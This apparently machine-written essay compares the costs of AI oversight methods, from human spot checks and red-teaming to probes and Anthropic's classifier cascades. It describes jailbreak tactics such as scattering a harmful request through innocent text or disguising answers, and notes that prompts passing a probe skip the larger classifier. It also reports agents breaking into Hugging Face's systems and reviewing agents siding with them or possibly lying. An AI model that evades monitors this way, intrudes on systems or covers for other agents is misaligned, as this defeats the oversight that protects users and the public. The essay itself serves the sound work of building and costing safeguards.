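# Fixed and recurring costs in AI oversight: when reusable tools pay off

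## How to compare a tool with checking case by case

Overseeing an AI system means checking its outputs and actions for any that could cause harm. Most of the systems that need oversight today are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of existing text. Companies run them as chatbots and as agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

A developer can pay for checking case by case, where a case is a single output, conversation or action. People read transcripts, or experts try to make the model misbehave, and the cost grows with the amount they check. Alternatively, the developer can pay mostly in advance to build a tool that then checks each case for a cent or less. The tool is often the better choice for a service with heavy traffic, but it can lose accuracy when the developer changes the model it was built for, and it may miss failures that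 a careful reader would have caught. Which option is better depends on a few numbers.

Factories met the same choice long ago. Satterthwaite and Grad (2022), in *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, split the cost of inspecting a batch of parts into overhead, which stays the same however many parts the inspector looks at, and a running cost for each part. (The year is that of the archive copy. The two men worked at General Electric, and their instructions are for a slide rule.)

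SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells a department-store example from *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Checking one transaction costs the store $0.25. One transaction in 1,000 contains a mistake, and correcting it later costs $500, so an unchecked transaction costs $0.50 on average and the store should check them all. To extend Deming's example, suppose the store can buy a $10,000 program for its tills that finds the same mistakes and costs nothing to run. The program saves $0.25 per transaction, so it pays for itself after 40,000 transactions. That takes eight days for a store with 5,000 transactions a day. A store with 5,000 a year needs eight years, and by then it may well have bought new tills and had to pay the programmer again.

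### What each method costs, and when

The build cost (F) is what a developer spends once to make an oversight tool, including data, labels, training and first validation. The per-case cost (c) is what the developer spends each time a person or machine checks a case. The developer also pays for upkeep at every model update, spending v to recheck the tool and, with probability p, a further r to repair it. An update here is any change to the deployed model, including compression, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and replacement by a new release.

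Nearly all the cost of human review is per case. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared people with AI models at screening videos for brand safety. It calculated the human cost as review time multiplied by hourly pay, and found every model far cheaper. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) put outsourced labelling at $0.08 an item, roughly 100 times the price of asking an LLM at the time. A long conversation takes longer to read, and four minutes at $30 an hour costs $2.00. Spot checks lower the total by covering only a sample. The cost of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures, also grows with the hours spent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against one set of safeguards at Anthropic.

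A text classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags harmful ones. It can be an LLM with written instructions, an LLM that its developer has fine-tuned on labelled examples, or something far smaller. It can monitor any model whose text it can read, but every check means running a second program. For an LLM classifier, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) computes the cost per case as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price. Prices differ roughly tenfold between classes of model. Averaging five answers for each score, as that benchmark does with some of its monitors, multiplies the output part of the cost by five. At the small end, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) ran a classifier based on word frequencies for $0.17 per million requests. On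 attack prompts like those in its training data, that classifier was about as accurate as much larger fine-tuned models.

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and flags a property such as harmful intent. To make one, a developer collects labeled prompts, runs them through the model, saves the activations from a middle layer, and fits weights so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Many probes also have a small component that combines the scores of different tokens. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. By contrast, monitoring every interaction with a second LLM could double the cost of the service if that LLM is about as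 capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less computation than LLM monitors.

The drawback of a probe is that its weights fit the activations of one particular model. An update may change how the same property appears in the activations, which makes the probe less accurate. How often this happens depends on the kind of update.

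Several other methods also have most of their cost up front. Interpretability tools help researchers work out what goes on inside a model. Automated auditors are AI agents that question and test another model in place of a human investigator. A formal specification is an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do, which lets a computer check a proof that the program does it. The table's ordering of methods is rough, and individual cases differ from it.

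| Method | Build cost | Upkeep at a model update | Per-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, spot checks | Low: guidelines and training | Low | High: minutes of a person's time |
| Red-teaming | Low | High: much of the work again | High: expert hours |
| LLM with written instructions | Low | Low | Moderate: tokens read and written |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | High: labelled data and training | Low to moderate | Low |
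| Probe | Moderate: mostly labelled data | Recheck, sometimes retraining | Close to zero |
| Interpretability tools | High | High if the tool fits one model only | Moderate: an expert reads the results |
| Automated auditors | Moderate | Low | Moderate: computation for each audit |
| Formal specification and proof | Very high | High if the program changes | Close to zero while it does not |

Training is often a small part of the cost of building a tool. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and gather data for each, and that a concept nobody thought of goes unmonitored. Validation also requires data. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built probes that stop an AI agent early when its task is heading for failure. They calculated that a developer needs about 149 fresh successful runs to certify, with 95%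 confidence, that the probes spare at least 98% of runs that would have succeeded, and 299 to certify 99%. The requirement doesn't depend on how good the probe is, so going from 98% to 99% doubles the data needed for any probe.

But repairing a tool should take less work than building it. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a comparable case, training language models to follow instructions. The first full round, for GPT-3, took about nine months. Later rounds took about three because the team could reuse much of the data and code.

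### The break-even formula

Suppose a developer expects K releases of a model, counting the first, and N cases under each. Checking them all by hand costs

K·N·c_review

The tool costs F at the start. The first release needs no recheck, because F already includes the first validation. Each of the K − 1 later releases costs v for the recheck and, on average, p·r for repairs. Running the tool on all the cases adds K·N·c_tool. The total is

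F + (K − 1)(v + p·r) + K·N·c_tool

At break-even the two totals are equal. Moving the running cost of the tool to the other side gives

F + (K − 1)(v + p·r) = K·N·(c_review − c_tool)

On the left stands everything the developer pays for having the tool, and on the right everything the tool saves by being cheaper for each case. Dividing by K(c_review − c_tool) leaves the break-even volume, the number of cases per release above which the tool is cheaper:

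N* = [F + (K − 1)(v + p·r)] / [K(c_review − c_tool)]

If the tool costs at least as much per case as the reviewer, it will never recover its fixed cost, however many cases it handles. If it costs more per case, each additional case adds to the loss.

For a single release, the formula simplifies to F / (c_review − c_tool). *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses this form for agents. An expensive model works through a set of tasks and a cheaper model then imitates the recorded examples, so the break-even point is the cost of recording them divided by the saving per task. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same form to a safety tool, but there N counts models, because the goal is to screen many variants of the same open model for weakened refusals. The slow way is to have each variant answer harmful requests and a judge model grade the answers. The tool instead finds the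 direction in a well-behaved reference model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and scores each variant by how closely its activations line up with that direction.

For variants of Meta's Llama model, the set-up took 455 seconds, each score about 90 seconds, and each behavioural test 572 seconds. Dividing the set-up time by the 482 seconds saved per model gives 0.94, so the tool takes slightly less time even for a single model. For five models it takes 907 seconds, compared with 2,862 for behavioural tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these times exclude choosing the layers by hand and producing the behavioural test results for other models that the calibration needs. The team already had those results, but a newcomer would have to produce them. On the Llama figures, each missing result adds about 572 seconds and delays the break-even point by a little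 more than one model.

The general formula assumes that N and the costs stay constant from release to release, and it ignores interest and the overhead of hiring and training reviewers. It also assumes that the recheck catches a stale tool before the tool does damage, and that each repair restores the tool fully at the same price. I would be surprised if the last assumption held for very long.

Full repair is the weakest of these assumptions. Leike, writing about training methods, expects that techniques that worked on earlier models will stop working on sufficiently capable ones. If the same happens to a monitor, repairing it will mean building a new one.

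### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer can build a monitor for F = $200,000. Each model update requires a recheck that costs v = $5,000, and in 40% of updates (p = 0.4) the monitor also needs a repair that costs r = $50,000. An average update therefore costs $5,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $25,000. A human review costs $2.00 per case and the monitor costs $0.01, so each case that moves from the reviewer to the monitor saves $1.99.

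| Releases (K) | Build and upkeep | Break-even cases per release (N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 100,500 |
| 2 | $225,000 | 56,500 |
| 6 | $325,000 | 27,200 |
| 12 | $475,000 | 19,900 |
| 24 | $775,000 | 16,200 |
| No limit | | 12,600 |

The volume falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. Splitting the formula in two explains why:

N* = (v + p·r) / (c_review − c_tool) + [F − (v + p·r)] / [K(c_review − c_tool)]

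The build cost appears only in the second term, which shrinks towards zero as K grows because more releases share it. The first term doesn't depend on K, because every release brings its own $25,000 of upkeep. The savings within that release have to cover this upkeep, which takes $25,000 / $1.99, or about 12,600 cases. Doubling the build cost to $400,000 raises the break-even volume for six releases to about 44,000 but leaves the long-run limit at about 12,600. If repairs become twice as frequent, the limit rises to about 22,600. If each update cost as much as the original build, reuse would bring no advantage, and N* would stay at 100,500 for any number of releases.

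Six releases involve five updates, so at p = 0.4 the developer should expect two repairs, but the actual number may differ. There is about an 8% chance of no repairs, in which case the monitor breaks even at 18,800 cases per release, and a 1% chance of five, which raises the break-even point to 39,800.

The comparison also changes a great deal if nobody intended to review every case. If reviewers would have read only one conversation in 100, review costs $0.02 per case on average, the monitor saves only a cent per case, and the break-even volume for six releases rises from 27,200 to about 5.4 million. The developer does get full coverage, which a sample does not provide. But a budget that compares the monitor with reviewing every case, when the real alternative was a small sample, overstates the savings about two hundredfold.

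### The cost of errors

The comparison so far assumes that the monitor and the reviewer are equally good. Satterthwaite and Grad's method allows for a difference. They assigned each defective part that inspection missed a cost equal to the cost of a complaint times the chance that one would follow. For an AI monitor, the extra cost per case is the share of cases that are harmful, times the difference in miss rate (the share of harmful cases that a check lets through) between the monitor and the reviewer, times the cost of one miss.

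Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor misses 10 percentage points more of these than the reviewer does, and each miss costs $5,000. The monitor's additional misses then add an average of 0.001 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $0.50 per case. Its saving per case drops from $1.99 to $1.49, and the break-even volume for six releases rises from 27,200 to about 36,400.

A gap of 10 points is plausible. When McKenzie and colleagues set their monitors to flag 1% of harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM caught 55%. Both are machines, so the result is little evidence of how either would compare with a person. Human reviewers get tired, and where a tool misses fewer cases than they do, the correction changes sign and the tool pays off sooner.

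The break-even volume rises much faster than the cost of a miss. It is about 54,700 cases per release at $10,000 a miss, 110,500 at $15,000, and more than 600,000 at $19,000. At $20,000, the extra cost reaches $2.00 per case, a cent more than the monitor saves, so replacing the reviewer with the monitor doesn't pay off at any volume. The monitor could still serve as a first filter before the reviewer.

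The comparison therefore depends heavily on the damage from a missed failure, which nobody can look up. That damage may fall on people outside the company, and a developer that counts only its own losses will use a lower estimate than they would. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* raises a related doubt about cost comparisons in general. Developers choose measures by the safety gained per unit of cost only in some situations, such as when they share the concerns of whoever is asking for more safety. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may instead pick whatever satisfies them.

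False alarms enter the sum in the same way, as the share of cases that are harmless, times the difference in false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a check flags), times the cost of one false alarm. That cost depends mostly on what happens after a flag. If the monitor wrongly flags one more harmless case in 100 than the reviewer would, and a person looks at each flag at a cost of $2.00, the extra false alarms add $0.02 per case, and the break-even volume rises only from 36,400 to about 36,800. If each flag blocks a customer and costs the company $50 in lost business, they add $0.50 per case, and the break-even volume rises to about 54,700. Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement without dollar figures. When they chose the score above which their probes raise a flag, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because they wanted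 the probes to almost never flag an ordinary prompt.

When failures cost little, the monitor should be compared with no checking rather than with case-by-case review. Suppose a miss costs only $1,000, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases and the monitor catches 80%. Reviewing a case then costs $2.00 and prevents $0.90 of damage on average, so by Deming's reasoning nobody should review every case. Compared with no checking, the monitor prevents $0.80 of damage per case on average and costs $0.01 per case to run. Over six releases, it earns back its $325,000 at about 68,600 cases per release.

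## Human spot checks and expert red-teaming

Checking cases by hand costs almost nothing to set up, so a company can start within days. Reviewers remain useful when the model changes, and they can flag problems their guidelines don't cover. The main weakness is that rare failures often don't appear in a sample small enough to afford.

### How many cases to check

Suppose a share q of a model's outputs is bad, and a reviewer who reads a bad one recognises it with probability d. A random check then finds a failure with probability qd and finds nothing with probability 1 − qd. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − qd)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

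1 − (1 − qd)^n

For 95% confidence, (1 − qd)^n has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qd). The numerator is very close to −3 and, when qd is small, the denominator is very close to −qd. That leaves

n ≈ 3 / (qd)

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also explains the 149 and 299 successful runs in the calculation by Ruan and colleagues, since 3/0.02 is 150 and 3/0.01 is 300. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

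If one output in 10,000 is bad and the reviewer never misses a bad one, the developer needs about 30,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Assuming each check takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, or $5, the checks cost $150,000. A reviewer who recognises only half of the bad outputs needs 60,000 checks, which cost $300,000. The developer has to repeat the checks when the model changes, because a clean sample from the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Checking six releases costs $900,000 even if the reviewer never misses a bad output.

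| Share of bad cases | Checks if the reviewer misses none | Cost at $5 a check | Cost if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $15 million | $30 million |

The formula does not include total traffic. A company with 100,000 conversations a month and a company with 50 million both need 30,000 checks to find a one-in-10,000 failure, provided they sample at random from the whole month. If the checks find no failures, either company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 is bad. That means fewer than 10 bad conversations a month for the smaller company, but it could still mean almost 5,000 for the larger one. Sampling also does not stop the failures it reveals. If the larger company had 5,000 bad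 conversations, its reviewers would read three of them on average. Reading all 50 million would cost $250 million a month.

Common failures are cheap to find. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used an automated monitor to check the reasoning that models write out before they answer, in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the older o3. At a rate of 2.1%, a perfect reviewer would need about 143 checks, costing roughly $700, to find an example. Showing that the new model is better takes more checks. Reviewers would have to read about 700 responses from each model, at a total cost of $7,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size with a standard statistical test.

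### What a check costs

Published prices run from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, and short texts are the cheapest. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, and the LLM GPT-5.2 did it for about $0.001. A usable answer can cost more than the advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, for $0.41 an example. The researchers had to pay all the workers but kept answers from only some, so each usable answer cost $0.93.

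Experts are far more expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,070 judgements of legal texts written by LLMs. Their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 a judgement, at rates of $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the others. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, and some of their tasks take several hours.

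Long documents are slow to check, whoever reads them. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets, by people and AI models, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that an expert who reviews every AI draft can work at most 3.7 times faster, however quickly the AI writes, because an expert needs 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a draft. At an assumed $60 an hour, each review costs $109.

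A range of $5 to $50 per reviewed item also appears in ContextQA's *The Real Cost of AI Agent Evaluation*, a blog post by a testing-software vendor. The post attributes the range to a 2026 article in *CIO* magazine and cites no underlying study. The range is plausible for reviews that take minutes rather than seconds, but it is too poorly sourced to base a budget on.

### How much reviewers miss

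Halving the recognition rate d raises costs as much as doubling the price of a check does, and d can be very low. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured the effect. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The 30,000 checks become about 220,000 if d is 13.6%, and 600,000 if it is 5%.

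Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the requests with a classifier, and the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes did no harm. But ordinary users behave similarly. They approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. However, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so the problem seems to be the frequent small requests more than the people.

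Reviewers are much more consistent when they have exact criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters who marked each criterion as pass or fail agreed 99.8% of the time. In GDPval, where experts chose the better piece of work overall, they agreed 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is a matter of taste, and reviewers who agree may still miss the same problems.

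Rest also reduces mistakes, but it takes time. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to prepare test data, and spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days to limit fatigue. A developer that updates its model every month can't wait that long.

A quick check can be a better buy than a careful one, because the cost of finding a failure, 3c/(qd), depends on the price of a check (c) divided by the recognition rate (d). A one-minute glance at $0.50 is a better buy than a perfect ten-minute read at $5 if it catches more than one bad case in ten. Even the distracted testers in Anthropic's experiment caught more than that on average.

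But the recognition rate depends on the failure. A reviewer who glances at a program has almost no chance of spotting a well-hidden security hole, and a thousand glances are hardly better. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* makes a similar argument about AI systems that are not much smarter than people. Given enough time, a person could probably understand almost any single action they take. In practice, the amount of human time the developer can spend on each action limits how subtle a failure the reviewer can catch.

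The same essay distinguishes between too few checks and checks that come too late, and both are problems for human review. Reading 30,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 31 full-time reviewers. If an agent must wait for approval before it acts, even one ten-minute review may be too slow.

### Red-teaming and outside audits

Red-teamers try the inputs they think most likely to cause a failure, so the share of bad cases among those they see is much higher than in ordinary traffic. Random checks for a one-in-a-million failure would cost $15 million, while an expert with a good guess might find it in an afternoon. But when experts find nothing, nobody can calculate from that result how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

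The external red-teaming of GPT-5 took over 400 people more than 5,000 hours, about three times the hours spent on Anthropic's classifiers. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost more than $500,000. In one part, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on requests for help planning violent attacks, and judged GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons. In another, two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. They reported 47 findings, which yielded 10 notable issues.

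Microsoft's red team also examined the model for several weeks, using more than 70 specialists and software that ran almost a million hostile conversations. OpenAI says that its campaigns built on how it had tested earlier models, so some of the planning carries over from one release to the next, but the testing itself has to start again for each one.

Outside audits in 2026 used fewer people but gave them much deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports three weeks of work by two researchers, about a dozen staff interviews, and a 61-page internal report. A similar exercise at Anthropic took one researcher three weeks, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

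Computing probably cost more than human labor in an August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is at most 18 person-days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they also used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read more material than three people could have read themselves. Even at $1,000 an hour, 18 eight-hour days of human work would have cost $144,000.

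### When checking by hand is the better choice

Checking by hand is best for a system that handles few cases or won't be used for long. If a clinic uses an LLM to draft 500 letters a month, someone can read them all for $2,500 a month. At that rate, the $200,000 monitor from the earlier example would take more than six years to recover its build cost, even with no upkeep, so it could not pay for itself during a three-month pilot.

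For a larger service, the choice depends on how rare the failure is. The same monitor costs $325,000 over six releases, or about $54,000 per release, which would pay for some 10,800 spot checks at $5 each. A perfect reviewer doing that many checks will probably find a failure that affects one case in 3,600. If the developer only wants to know whether a failure occurs at all, spot checks are cheaper for failures more common than that, and the monitor is cheaper for rarer ones. If the reviewer misses half of the failures, the threshold is one case in 1,800. This comparison assumes that the monitor can recognise the failure. It often can't when the failure is of a new kind, and then people are the better choice at any volume.

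People also have an advantage when a single miss could do serious damage, provided they read carefully and haven't already approved dozens of requests that day. Anthropic still advises Claude Code users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Human review works poorly when failures are rare and traffic is heavy. It works worst when the developer needs to stop each failure before it causes harm, because reviewers must then check every case in time.

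### Whether AI reviewers make people unnecessary

Much evidence suggests that AI models can take over this work. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had let through. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an LLM checked 522 summaries about 15 times faster than human annotators and outperformed them on almost every measure.

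Labeling with a model instead of people usually saves a lot of money, but not always. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for an expensive commercial model, compared with £0.41 (about $0.55) for labels from three crowdworkers. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost a quarter of a cent per example.

To measure how good an AI reviewer is, someone has to know the right answers independently of it. In the customer-support study, an expert auditor supplied them. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands were planted. OpenAI estimated that its deception monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations by testing it on a set in which the deceptive ones were already known. The AI judge in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, costs only about $0.27 a report, but testing such judges required PhD-level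 annotators to label 3,695 items. Two people labelled each item, and a third settled disagreements.

An AI reviewer can't provide these answers for itself, because any failure it can't detect would be missing from the answers too. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Planted failures are known without relying on a model to detect them, but they cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

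The AI rater in *MKA* agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts, while people agreed with one another on 99.8%, so the AI rater disagreed with a person 19 times as often as another person did. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, even a 1% error rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real failure. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with one another, but Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute for them.

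The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the current state of AI oversight. METR writes that its AI agents missed data, invented differences between two datasets and often took the side of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had lied, because the model they ran on had also taken part in the break-in. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to spot-check. Without the agents, however, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

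The objection is largely correct for routine cases, and a developer that pays people to read them all is probably wasting money. But the developer still needs a smaller set of cases that people have labelled very carefully. Such a set is hard to collect from ordinary traffic when failures are rare. If one case in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million random cases to find 150 examples, so most examples will have to come from red-teamers.

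## Anthropic's classifiers for live conversations

A reviewer who reads a transcript the next day is too late to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore runs programs, called Constitutional Classifiers, that check each conversation while its model Claude is still answering and can cut the answer off. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the company redesigned them several times and published each design's relative running cost, which shows how far engineering can lower a per-case cost.

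The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a non-expert would need a jailbreak that works on nearly all of them.

### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had an LLM write example questions and answers for each kind. Programs then translated the examples, rephrased them or recast them as known jailbreaks. The team used this data to fine-tune two LLMs as classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer token by token and stops it if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the constitution and retrain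 the classifiers without a new round of human labelling.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for everyday use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, a fifth of the rate assumed above for GPT-5's testers. Bounties are cheap because most attackers earn little or nothing, but the $95,000 excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programme.

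For a more practical version, the team fine-tuned a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. The guarded model blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet on its own. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computing cost by 23.7%.

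That percentage comes from token counts and prices. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. At Anthropic's list prices of the time, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, Sonnet cost about 6.7 cents per exchange. Haiku cost $0.80 per million tokens read, so the two classifiers together cost about 1.6 cents per exchange, 97% of it for reading prompts.

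A company can publish a recurring cost as a percentage overhead without revealing its computing bill. Multiplying that percentage by the cost of serving one exchange gives the per-case cost c. But the percentage also depends on the model being guarded. The same two classifiers would add less than 5% to the cost of running a model five times as expensive as Sonnet, although they would cost the same to run.

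### Reusing the model's own computation

Claude already has to process every prompt, so a classifier that reuses this work avoids most of the extra computation. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two such classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. One was a linear probe on the model's activations. For the other, they retrained a copy of the model's last layer to judge whether a prompt was harmful, using the output of the model's earlier layers as input. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons.

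The retrained layer was about as accurate as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation, and the team estimated that the layer adds 4.25%. The best probes add about 0.1% and did at least as well as a separate classifier that adds 2%. The 4.25% and 0.1% figures are only illustrative, because the team could not reveal the model's architecture for commercial reasons. Still, one layer of a large model clearly needs much less computation than a whole second model.

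The team also used these probes to decide which prompts a full-sized classifier should see. That cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, the attacks in the test came from people who had been trying to fool other classifiers. Nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, and a prompt that gets past a probe never reaches the full-sized classifier.

### Checking the question and answer together

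Further red-teaming exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a longer text that looked innocent. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers then found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query. But the new design needed a Haiku-sized model to check the answers, which a smaller model had done before, and it used 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. If the old pair added 23.7% to the cost of serving Claude, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

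### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a large classifier that costs about three times as much to run. A flag from the small classifier leads to this second check rather than a refusal, so the team could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

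Let a check by the large classifier cost 1, a check by the small one s, and let f be the share of exchanges that the small one escalates. If escalated exchanges are of average length, the cost per exchange is

s + f

With s = 0.33 and f = 0.10, the cost is 0.43 of a full check. The small classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that cost, the same share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

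The saving shrinks as the escalated share grows. The table also includes the case where the first check is a probe that uses almost no compute.

| Share escalated | Cost with small classifier first | Saving | Cost with probe first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34 | 2.9-fold | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| 5.5% | 0.39 | 2.6-fold | 0.055 | 18-fold |
| 10% | 0.43 | 2.3-fold | 0.10 | 10-fold |
| 25% | 0.58 | 1.7-fold | 0.25 | 4-fold |
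| 50% | 0.83 | 1.2-fold | 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 67% | 1.00 | None | 0.67 | 1.5-fold |
| 100% | 1.33 | Costs a third more | 1.00 | None |

The cascade runs the small classifier on every exchange and the large one only on exchanges the small one passes on. Because the small classifier costs a third as much to run as the large one, the cascade can cut costs by at most a factor of three compared with running the large classifier on everything. It saves nothing once two thirds of the traffic reaches the large classifier.

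Anthropic's cascade nevertheless cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer large classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and running on a more efficient pipeline, alone cut the cost threefold. That leaves a reduction of about 1.8-fold for the cascade, compared with 2.3-fold in the table. Rounding could explain much of the difference, since if the threefold reduction was really 2.5-fold, about 2.2-fold is left for the cascade. Either way, the newer model and pipeline saved more than the cascade did.

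### Adding a probe

In the final design, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the small classifier. Such a probe needs little computation. In the team's example for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

With s close to zero, the cost is f. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055 of a full check, down from 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the large classifier with roughly equal weights. The two tend to make different mistakes, and on recorded attacks the combination did better than either alone.

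| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

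The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the exchange classifier, but the exchange classifier used an unusually large amount. Compared with the old pair of classifiers, the final system uses about 1/29 of the compute, or 3.5%. Anthropic reports in its summary that the overhead is roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is close to the 0.8% obtained by taking 3.5% of the old pair's 23.7% overhead, although the 1% and 23.7% figures are for different guarded models.

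Anthropic also says that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. But when the team rebuilt the old design for the new paper, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the drop from there to 0.05% is about a third. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The cost also depends on the users. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and in 2025 Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a very difficult chemistry test. If a company that mostly serves chemists had to escalate 25% of its traffic, it would pay about 4.5 times as much per exchange for this design as Anthropic does.

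### Whether the cheaper designs are as hard to break

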